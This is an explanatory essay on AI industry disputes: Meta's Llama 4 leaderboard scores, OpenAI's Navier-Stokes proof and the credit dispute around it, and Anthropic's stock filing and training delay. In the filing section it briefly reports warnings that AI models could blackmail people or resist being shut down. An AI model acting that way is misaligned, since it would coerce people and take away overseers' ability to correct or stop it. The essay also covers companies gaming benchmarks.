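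$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points means winning 53%.

The version of Llama 4 that scored 1417 on LMArena was different from the one people could download. Meta called it an "experimental chat version" in its post and said in a note on the Llama website that it had been optimised for conversation. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, called the results "fake" because Meta hadn't released the model behind its main marketing claim. VentureBeat quotes him describing the LMArena version as juvenile and full of emojis, while the downloadable version seemed "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone.

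Meta had partly disclosed the difference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But someone choosing a model to download would naturally assume that the advertised score applied to it.

LMArena responded within three days, saying in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to please voters. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to update its rules and added the downloadable version to the site. By April 12 that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautioned that scores often differed only slightly and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic, so 32nd place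 probably made Maverick look worse than it was.

### The argument over private testing

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested that Meta's entry was part of a wider problem. The researchers examined records of about two million comparisons involving 243 models. Besides the 27 Meta versions already mentioned, they found 16 more on LMArena's ranking for models that handle images. They also found that Google had tested 10 versions privately, but they found no private tests by university labs.

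They also tried the method themselves by entering two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A company that entered both and published only the better score would gain several places.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a company that publishes its best score benefits from noise. If each score has a standard error of about 10 points, roughly that of the researchers' test, the best of 27 identical copies will be about 20 points too high on average.

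LMArena's better answer was that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. It estimated the remaining advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also criticised the researchers' simulation, in which private testing added as much as 100 points, because the result depended on how much they assumed versions differ. The paper also reports the simulation inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

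New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from a real difference between versions. A company can test many styles of answer, learn which one voters like and enter a model that uses it. That model will keep its high score even if it is no better at mathematics or programming. Willison was disappointed that LMArena didn't address the incentive to do this in its first reply. LMArena also said that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with Maverick's score of 1417.

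The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all LMArena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react. It also said that any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed.

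Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and LMArena needed those companies to keep submitting models. LMArena later changed its rules so that if a company has privately tested more than 10 models at once, the site marks the released model's score as provisional until it has collected enough new votes.

### The accusation of training on test questions

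A more serious accusation appeared on a Chinese-language forum soon after the launch. An anonymous poster who claimed to work on AI at Meta wrote that the company's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the model's training data to produce a "presentable" result. A model trained this way may have memorised the answers. VentureBeat couldn't verify the post, and many readers doubted that it was authentic.

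Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, replied that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the mixed results to hosting companies that hadn't yet set the models up properly. Setup errors can make a model perform worse, but they don't explain why Meta had advertised a score from a different version.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This supports the complaint about Maverick but not the anonymous accusation, because choosing the best version for each test is different from training on the answers. LeCun was leaving Meta on bad terms and said he had hardly been involved in its language models since the first Llama,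 so his account is believable mainly because it fits what outsiders had already found.

### Meta's reorganisation

The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) mentions a report that Meta had delayed Llama 4 several times because the model fell short on technical benchmarks. DeepSeek's cheap models had added to the pressure on Meta since January. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's older research lab, FAIR, announced her departure the week before the launch.

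In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth until the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it. Meta never released it. *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes about the models, attributes the decision to poor performance.

The larger changes began in June, when Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang took charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and of a small group inside it, TBD Lab, which builds Meta's most advanced models. Meta offered some researchers from rival companies up to $100 million to join. In October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab.

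LeCun, who had founded FAIR in 2013, now reported to Wang. Smith (2025), citing the Financial Times, wrote in November that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and start a company. LeCun thinks large language models will not lead to superintelligence, so he had reason to object to the new direction regardless of who led it. Meta released its next flagship models in 2026 under a new name, Muse.

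### Why the two disputes ended differently

LeCun directly connected the benchmark dispute with the reorganisation. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and "sidelined the entire GenAI organization". If so, the dispute's most important effect was on Zuckerberg himself. He could already see internal test results, but he may have learned from the public reaction how far he could trust the people presenting them.

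Model quality is a simpler explanation, and probably the more important one. On the combined benchmark index on Epoch AI's *o3* page, the released o3 ranks first among the 107 models tracked when it came out. Maverick ranked 15th of 101 ten days earlier. Since then, o3 has fallen to 83rd of 240 and Maverick to 160th of 248. OpenAI's customers still got the leading model, though it fell short of what the preview had promised, while Meta's got one that trailed its rivals even on undisputed tests.

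Llama 4 had missed its targets before the launch, and Behemoth was in trouble before the Scale AI deal, so Meta would have had good reason to reorganise even if it had never entered the experimental version on LMArena. LeCun himself gave causes other than the benchmark dispute. He complained that product teams had used only safe, proven ideas, and Windows Central reports that he blamed Zuckerberg for pushing the division to move too fast. The dispute may have made Zuckerberg more willing to replace the group's leaders instead of giving them another year, but LeCun's interview is weak evidence even for this.

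OpenAI and Meta also disclosed different things at the start. Readers of ARC Prize's December 2024 report knew about o3's extra compute, its cost and its training on public puzzles, so the lower scores in April surprised them less. OpenAI had been much less open about FrontierMath, but it was Epoch AI that apologised and promised to tell contributors about funding in future. By then, OpenAI had commissioned more problems from Epoch AI.

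Meta had less to fear from investors than OpenAI did, because it paid for its AI work out of advertising revenue. On April 30, less than four weeks after the Llama 4 launch, it raised its January plan for 2025 capital spending to $64–72 billion. The groups that had built Llama 4 lost influence and staff while Meta's total AI spending rose.

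## OpenAI's mathematics announcements of 2026

A mathematical proof is harder to exaggerate than a benchmark score because a computer can check it line by line. In 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open mathematics problems, most of them found by an unreleased model. The most famous was its September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, a project it started after hearing a rumour about a rival. A computer check confirmed that the proof was correct, but people still argued over who deserved credit for the approach. OpenAI soon changed how it released its results because of this argument and the one over how quickly AI labs were publishing proofs.

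### From the Erdős claim to new results

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved 10 of these problems and made progress on 11 more. In fact the model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom had marked the problems as open because he didn't know about those papers. He called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

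Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it takes a different ability from proving something new. A computer check wouldn't have caught Weil's mistake, because it would accept any correct proof, whether old or new.

Seven months later, in May 2026, OpenAI published a real Erdős result, a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* recalls that an unreleased model found the disproof during testing. OpenAI then added ten more results, in fields from coding theory to cryptography, from an early version of the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra.

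*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as putting the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 at its public prices, or about $200 each. That covers only the text the model generated to find the solutions, not the later work people did with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

OpenAI was already talking to mathematicians about what such models would do to their profession. In early August it invited leading mathematicians to its San Francisco offices for a day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk there called "The End of Mathematics". He thought that high-quality research might stop and human expertise might be lost altogether.

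### What OpenAI proved

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ measures its internal friction, and $f$ is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up what causes it. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

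Nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must keep doing so, or whether its velocity can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem allows four kinds of answer. Options A and B require a proof that the motion always stays smooth without an outside force, either in unlimited space or in a box that repeats in every direction. Options C and D require an example of blow-up in one of those settings and allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's model proved C and D. This answers the prize question as Fefferman set it, but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

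OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

### A rumour and 88 hours of work

The order of events matters for the dispute that followed. The table combines OpenAI's dates with those given by Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was working on similar problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic.

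| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove blow-up for two related sets of fluid equations |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and sets the new model to work on the open ones |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours |
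| September 5 | OpenAI's model finds the Navier-Stokes proof |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and speaks to Buckmaster |
| September 8 | Buckmaster publishes his account, and OpenAI announces its proof a few hours later |

OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 copies of the model as agents that could work on parts of the task independently and message each other. The agents finished in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

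OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier-Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026). Figures published by OpenAI and quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) allow a more exact estimate. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, including about 130 billion on Navier-Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost a customer $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's prices. The Navier-Stokes share would then be $6.5 million, more than 30,000 times the average cost of the earlier ten results. OpenAI's own cost may have been quite different, since the model that did the work isn't for sale.

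OpenAI decided to start the project because of private talk about someone else's result, before Buckmaster and Alpöge had published anything. Sam Altman wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The rumour that the pair had solved Navier-Stokes was also wrong. They had proved blow-up for three other sets of equations, all with a smooth outside force. One of these was the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They thought they had a similar result for a version of Navier-Stokes with weaker friction, but they hadn't finished checking it.

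Even a false rumour can make an expensive project look worthwhile. Suppose OpenAI had valued a proof at $100 million in publicity and scientific standing. Spending $15 million on an attempt would make sense only if the chance of success were above 15%. The chance might not seem that high for a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years, but it would if somebody had apparently just solved it with a similar model. Willison compared this with computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone else to find it with AI agents.

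The second reason OpenAI gave for the project was the new model's sudden improvement. The company already tested its models on open research problems during development, so it would probably have tried this one on some famous problems anyway. The rumour explains why OpenAI started on September 1 and may explain why it spent so much.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked together for most of a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster said the work was a personal collaboration that involved neither man's employer. He credited the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups with an outside force.

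In Buckmaster's account, the OpenAI mathematician he wrote to on September 3 replied the same day, offering free computing power and asking for details so that they could avoid competing. Buckmaster suggested talking the following week. The agents were still running, so before the company had its proof, at least one person at OpenAI knew that the pair was about to publish.

They spoke on September 6, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, joined the calls. Buckmaster says he received two offers. Under the first, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would follow with Navier-Stokes the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write the paper presenting OpenAI's proof and credit the model. He says Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out because he worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster refused both and said he would go public if OpenAI went ahead as planned, and he says the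 reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

Bubeck has called the accusations false and inflammatory. OpenAI says it contacted the pair because it believed they had also solved Navier-Stokes, and that it offered to publish at the same time and credit them as first. Both accounts say OpenAI proposed a coordinated release, but they differ on how it treated Alpöge and whether anyone threatened Buckmaster. Outsiders have no recording or transcript that would settle either point.

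They also differ on how independently the model worked. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement. During the call he learned that a whole team had been involved, and that the team had started with the version without an outside force and given the model easier problems first.

The more important question for other researchers is whether OpenAI's model learned from the pair's work. Buckmaster put his drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI later said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication, and that nobody had looked up the pair's data. But it said "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped improve its models.

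*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher who knows Buckmaster slightly, distinguishes three possibilities. OpenAI could have used confidential drafts, which would be a serious breach. It could have learned only that an approach was promising, which would be unfair given how much more computing power it had. Or it could have found a similar method independently. The researcher points out that removing a user's name from a conversation doesn't remove the mathematical ideas in it, but thinks the evidence can't support an accusation of theft, which Buckmaster hasn't made.

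There is no direct evidence for the first possibility, though the dates allow it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their main results about two weeks before OpenAI began training the new model. But the model solved more than 100 other long-standing problems within weeks, so it could do difficult mathematics without their drafts. OpenAI also says that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. For the Euler equations, the results themselves differ, since OpenAI's requires no outside force.

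OpenAI has admitted part of the second possibility by saying that the rumour prompted its work. It is still unclear whether OpenAI also heard about the pair's approach. Buckmaster was suspicious when he learned that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. But the official problem statement explicitly allows such a force, so a model that had read it could have tried that route without a hint.

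The dispute also led Buckmaster and Alpöge to release everything in a hurry, though they had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable. Buckmaster called the Euler paper "AI slop" and apologised for it.

### The press call and its timing

OpenAI presented the result to reporters on a September 8 call. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted this with Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had published Lean versions that anyone could check. The comparison was soon out of date, since OpenAI's post that day linked to its paper and Lean proof. But reporters on a press call can't assess a proof of that length, and the BBC's headline, which the Belgian researcher quotes, was about a 90-year-old problem cracked in 88 hours.

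OpenAI said it wouldn't claim the $1 million prize, and presented the proof as evidence of how fast its systems were improving. A company would also want future shareholders to hear that. In June, OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft for a share offering, and US law restricts what a company may say publicly around an offering. The rumour that started the project had also credited a breakthrough to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for both investors and customers.

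No published document connects the share offering to the announcement, so its influence is only an inference. OpenAI says it had heard a rumour and had a much better model, which is enough to explain the project. The offering more plausibly influenced how OpenAI presented the result than its decision to attempt the problem.

The announcement also came two days after OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown in AI development. The model had already found its proof by then, and the chief scientist may well have known. Seeing a new model solve such a problem in four days could have prompted the call, but no public evidence shows that it did. The announcement didn't necessarily contradict the call, since publishing a finished proof doesn't speed up the next model. But spending millions of dollars to match a competitor's rumoured result is a clear example of the kind of race that a slowdown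 would be meant to prevent.

The publicity may have hurt OpenAI's business. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reports that large companies demanded new guarantees or cut back their use of AI models because they feared labs could learn from their confidential work. The companies were worried about Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so the Navier-Stokes dispute can't be the only cause. OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out.

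### The Fields Medalists' declaration

On September 11, three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to add their names. The signatories objected to labs racing to show off their models by solving famous problems. They wrote that solving problems is only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight", and that the "mass production" of AI proofs could damage the human culture that creates such understanding. They saw mathematics as an early case of what would happen to other professions.

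Terence Tao's signature stood out because he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies had become focused on building powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society". Other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics that week, but they had begun organising it before the Navier-Stokes news. So the discontent predated the announcement, but the announcement probably explains why so many medallists were willing to sign at once.

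Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medalist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but didn't sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he wrote that mathematicians have always differed over whether they solve problems in order to understand or seek understanding in order to solve problems. He thought both attitudes had been good for the subject and didn't want to tell many colleagues, or himself, that theirs was wrong. He also feared that mathematicians would split into hostile camps.

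He did accept the medallists' point that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. He made no progress on the theorem, but he later understood that part of algebra much better than he would have otherwise.

Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of its most expensive ones, but had never paid him. His research had suffered from the progress of AI. His group in Cambridge had hoped to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, but language models had learned to prove theorems without the group's work.

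His disagreement with the signatories matters for how a lab should respond. A lab that publishes hundreds of unexplained proofs has contributed very little if understanding is the only goal. But if solutions also have value in themselves, publishing them quickly does some good, and the main task is to limit the harm to students and to the people who have to check the proofs.

### An advisory group without a veto

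On September 21, nine mathematicians, including Gowers, announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of the members about setting up an external advisory board. Those members agreed with OpenAI to create an independent group instead and invited the others to join.

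Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that the group grew out of OpenAI's response to the medallists' declaration. This is good evidence that public criticism changed OpenAI's behaviour, since he was a member and wrote the day after the launch. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI instead emphasised that the speed of the new model's progress had surprised even the company's own mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to prepare the field. Both explanations are probably true. OpenAI had more than 100 further results to publish, and after the events of early September it had good reason not to publish them alone.

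The nine members take no payment from any AI company. The institute provides legal, technical and press support. Hairer said they had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. The group offers advice to any lab whose models are likely to have a major effect on mathematics. Member Melanie Matchett Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the group's aim was to serve the best interests of mathematics (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

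The group has no power to delay or stop a release, and it says so on its website. It has two weaker forms of influence. It publishes its recommendations, so outsiders can compare them with what a lab does, and its members could embarrass OpenAI by resigning. Its confidentiality obligations limit its influence, because members who learn about a result early can't warn colleagues working on the same problem.

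OpenAI asked for help with one immediate task, deciding how to release its backlog of results. AGMAI invited suggestions from other mathematicians and published general recommendations on September 29. That left OpenAI one week to apply them before its next release.

### The releases of October 6 and October 26

On October 6 OpenAI posted its backlog on GitHub, a website for sharing code. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) that the collection held 719 manuscripts by October 16, after three withdrawals. A summary published with The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) gives the number of findings as more than 350. This number is presumably lower because some findings needed more than one manuscript.

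The most striking of the October proofs was of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that one of the October proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

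OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company drew on AGMAI's advice. Compared with the September announcement, several things had changed:

- **Credit.** The Navier-Stokes paper named only OpenAI as its author, which the Belgian researcher had criticised because it hid who had contributed what. The October release had rules for citing and revising papers, though OpenAI admitted that its citations still needed work.
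- **Failed attempts.** OpenAI published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, so readers could weigh its successes against its failures.
- **Methods.** It also released ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the computing used. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service.
- **Checking.** Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI promised to add more.
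- **Hosting.** OpenAI kept the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository, but said it was still looking for a site run by mathematicians that would meet the group's guidelines.

The release did little about the medallists' main complaint, the volume of AI proofs. OpenAI had begun training the model 39 days earlier, so the model had produced an average of more than 18 manuscripts a day. Even a mathematician who could check and understand one a week would need nearly 14 years to read all 722. Lean reduces this work because nobody has to search a verified proof for errors, but people still have to find out what is new in it, whether someone else had the idea first, and why the argument works.

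For the same reason, three withdrawals in ten days is few but not very informative. Authors usually withdraw a paper after someone finds a problem with it, and few people can have read more than a small part of the collection in ten days.

On October 15 the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced that it, OpenAI and Anthropic would provide $15 million in money and resources for mathematicians who evaluate AI results. OpenAI's share was $5 million, somewhat less than the Navier-Stokes proof alone would have cost at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Here an announcement led to funding for the mathematicians who had to deal with its consequences. OpenAI also promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results.

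OpenAI took a different approach on October 26. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and announced only three results. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study each result. The experts recommended releasing each one in a different way.

The first result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies several other central conjectures. The second disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any computer program needs to solve certain logic puzzles. The third concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

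| | September 8 | October 6 | October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | One Millennium Prize Problem | 722 manuscripts | Three major results |
| Outside advice on the release | None reported, apart from talks with Buckmaster | AGMAI | Experts in each field |
| Lean proofs | Yes | For many of the results | For local smoothing |
| Help with understanding | A written proof | Ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and promised workshops | Study groups led by outside experts |

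OpenAI also waited longer to announce the local smoothing proof than the Navier-Stokes result, which it announced two days after completing the Lean proof. The model found the local smoothing proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day, but OpenAI held the result back for another week. That wait was still much shorter than review at an ordinary mathematics journal, which can take a year or more.

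The October 26 release came closest to what the medallists had asked for, because OpenAI treated a correct proof as the start of the work. It is unclear how much of the change came from their criticism. Three results are easier to assign to experts than several hundred, so OpenAI might have used shepherds anyway. But it said it was changing its process in response to feedback from academics, and the order of events, from the declaration to AGMAI and the October releases, supports this.

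Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard University on October 22 and 23. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with AI companies, guided by mathematicians and centred on people, especially students. It also recommends that departments give more weight to explaining and organising results when they judge research in hiring. The meeting ended three days before OpenAI's second October release, too late to have been the source of the shepherd idea.

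OpenAI continued to widen its scientific publishing on November 15, when it opened a blog for scientific results, described in *Our new blog for science*. Outside researchers can contribute accounts of their own work with AI, and the company promised guidance on checking results and on where its methods fall short.

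## Anthropic's stock market filing and its announced slowdown

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic presented the use of AI to speed up AI research as central to its business. But on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to make it safer. Investors bought $93.5 billion of shares between the two dates, and the price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement.

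### Money raised and money promised

Anthropic had plenty of cash when it filed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, split the $131 billion into $112 billion of cash and $19 billion of short-term investments as of June 30. This money earned $1.1 billion in interest in six months, more than the company lost on its operations.

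*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's figures for the first half of 2026. Revenue was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation. The operating loss was $693 million. In an amended filing on November 2, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of roughly $17 billion, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Investors still saw a slowdown, and Mowshowitz put growth for the quarter at "only" 45%. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* suggested that the company had waited too long to go public.

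Anthropic needs to keep growing because of its compute commitments. In late October, Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both put these at roughly $800 billion, well above the $518 billion minimum in Peterson's earlier count of infrastructure obligations. On November 6, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gave a figure of $895.4 billion.

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, called the $81 billion offering the largest on record. When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Of this, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders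 who were selling, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately.

Together the two sales brought in $117.6 billion before expenses. With the June holdings, that makes about $249 billion, less than a third of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers or further fundraising, so a delay that let a rival overtake Anthropic's models could be very expensive.

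### Shareholders without control

Anthropic describes its structure as "novel" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It has five classes of shares and is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

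| Class | Holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |

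Public shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders or elect most of the directors. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its shares pay them nothing. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and the trust to take over then. He considers the trust a reasonable body for general governance but not one designed for AI safety.

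This structure protects Anthropic's founders from shareholders' votes, so Amodei didn't need the new shareholders' permission for the November delay, and they couldn't have removed him for it. They could still sell their shares, and a falling price would have made it harder to raise more money and to keep employees who are partly paid in shares. Like OpenAI's board in 2023, the founders still depend on investors and staff who can go elsewhere.

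### How the S-1 describes danger

Amodei has written about AI's dangers at length. In his longest essay on them, published in January and covered by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, he wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its own successors. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he said governments were responding to AI too slowly and compared them to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

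A prospectus differs from other public statements because investors can sue over it. The website The State of AI argued in September that existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity or its future, had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss. Warnings made the company look responsible and attracted staff, but in a prospectus they would become legal statements about what management believed could go wrong. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned that month, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor wondered how the company's lawyers would word the risk for investors.

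Readers of the finished S-1 disagreed about how it presented the dangers of AI. The Register emphasised warnings that Anthropic's models could blackmail people, resist being shut down or create "existential risks" to society. Mowshowitz thought the company had played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment, the work of making models follow human intentions and values, mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, it was claiming a grand mission while trying to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a few alarming phrases take up little of the 94 pages of risks that Parekh counted.

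The contrast is sharper on AI that improves AI, which Amodei had treated in January as a reason for urgency. Mowshowitz writes that in the S-1, Anthropic makes "closing the loop", or using AI models to build better ones, the core of its business plan and tells investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. His paraphrase may be blunter than Anthropic's wording, but it fits the company's recent record. Ortutay reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

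In the S-1, Anthropic also warned that its public positions on safety might bring political retaliation, which it had already experienced. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an August 27 federal court ruling that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against the company with a supply-chain designation. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported in June, when the government had cut off access to Fable 5, that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had made it more attractive to engineers it wanted to hire. One of those fights was over the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous weapons. A reputation for caution can therefore help a lab recruit while making its shares harder to sell.

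### The November announcement

In September Amodei had proposed a three-step plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Labs would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace of development, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Mowshowitz likewise understood the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own but considered slowing down useful only if the whole industry did it.

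In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed on November 30 five elements of a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI building better AI, and government power to slow development. He also described what Anthropic was already doing on its own.

- **Training.** Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei gave two main reasons: to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January.
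- **Releases.** It paused general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
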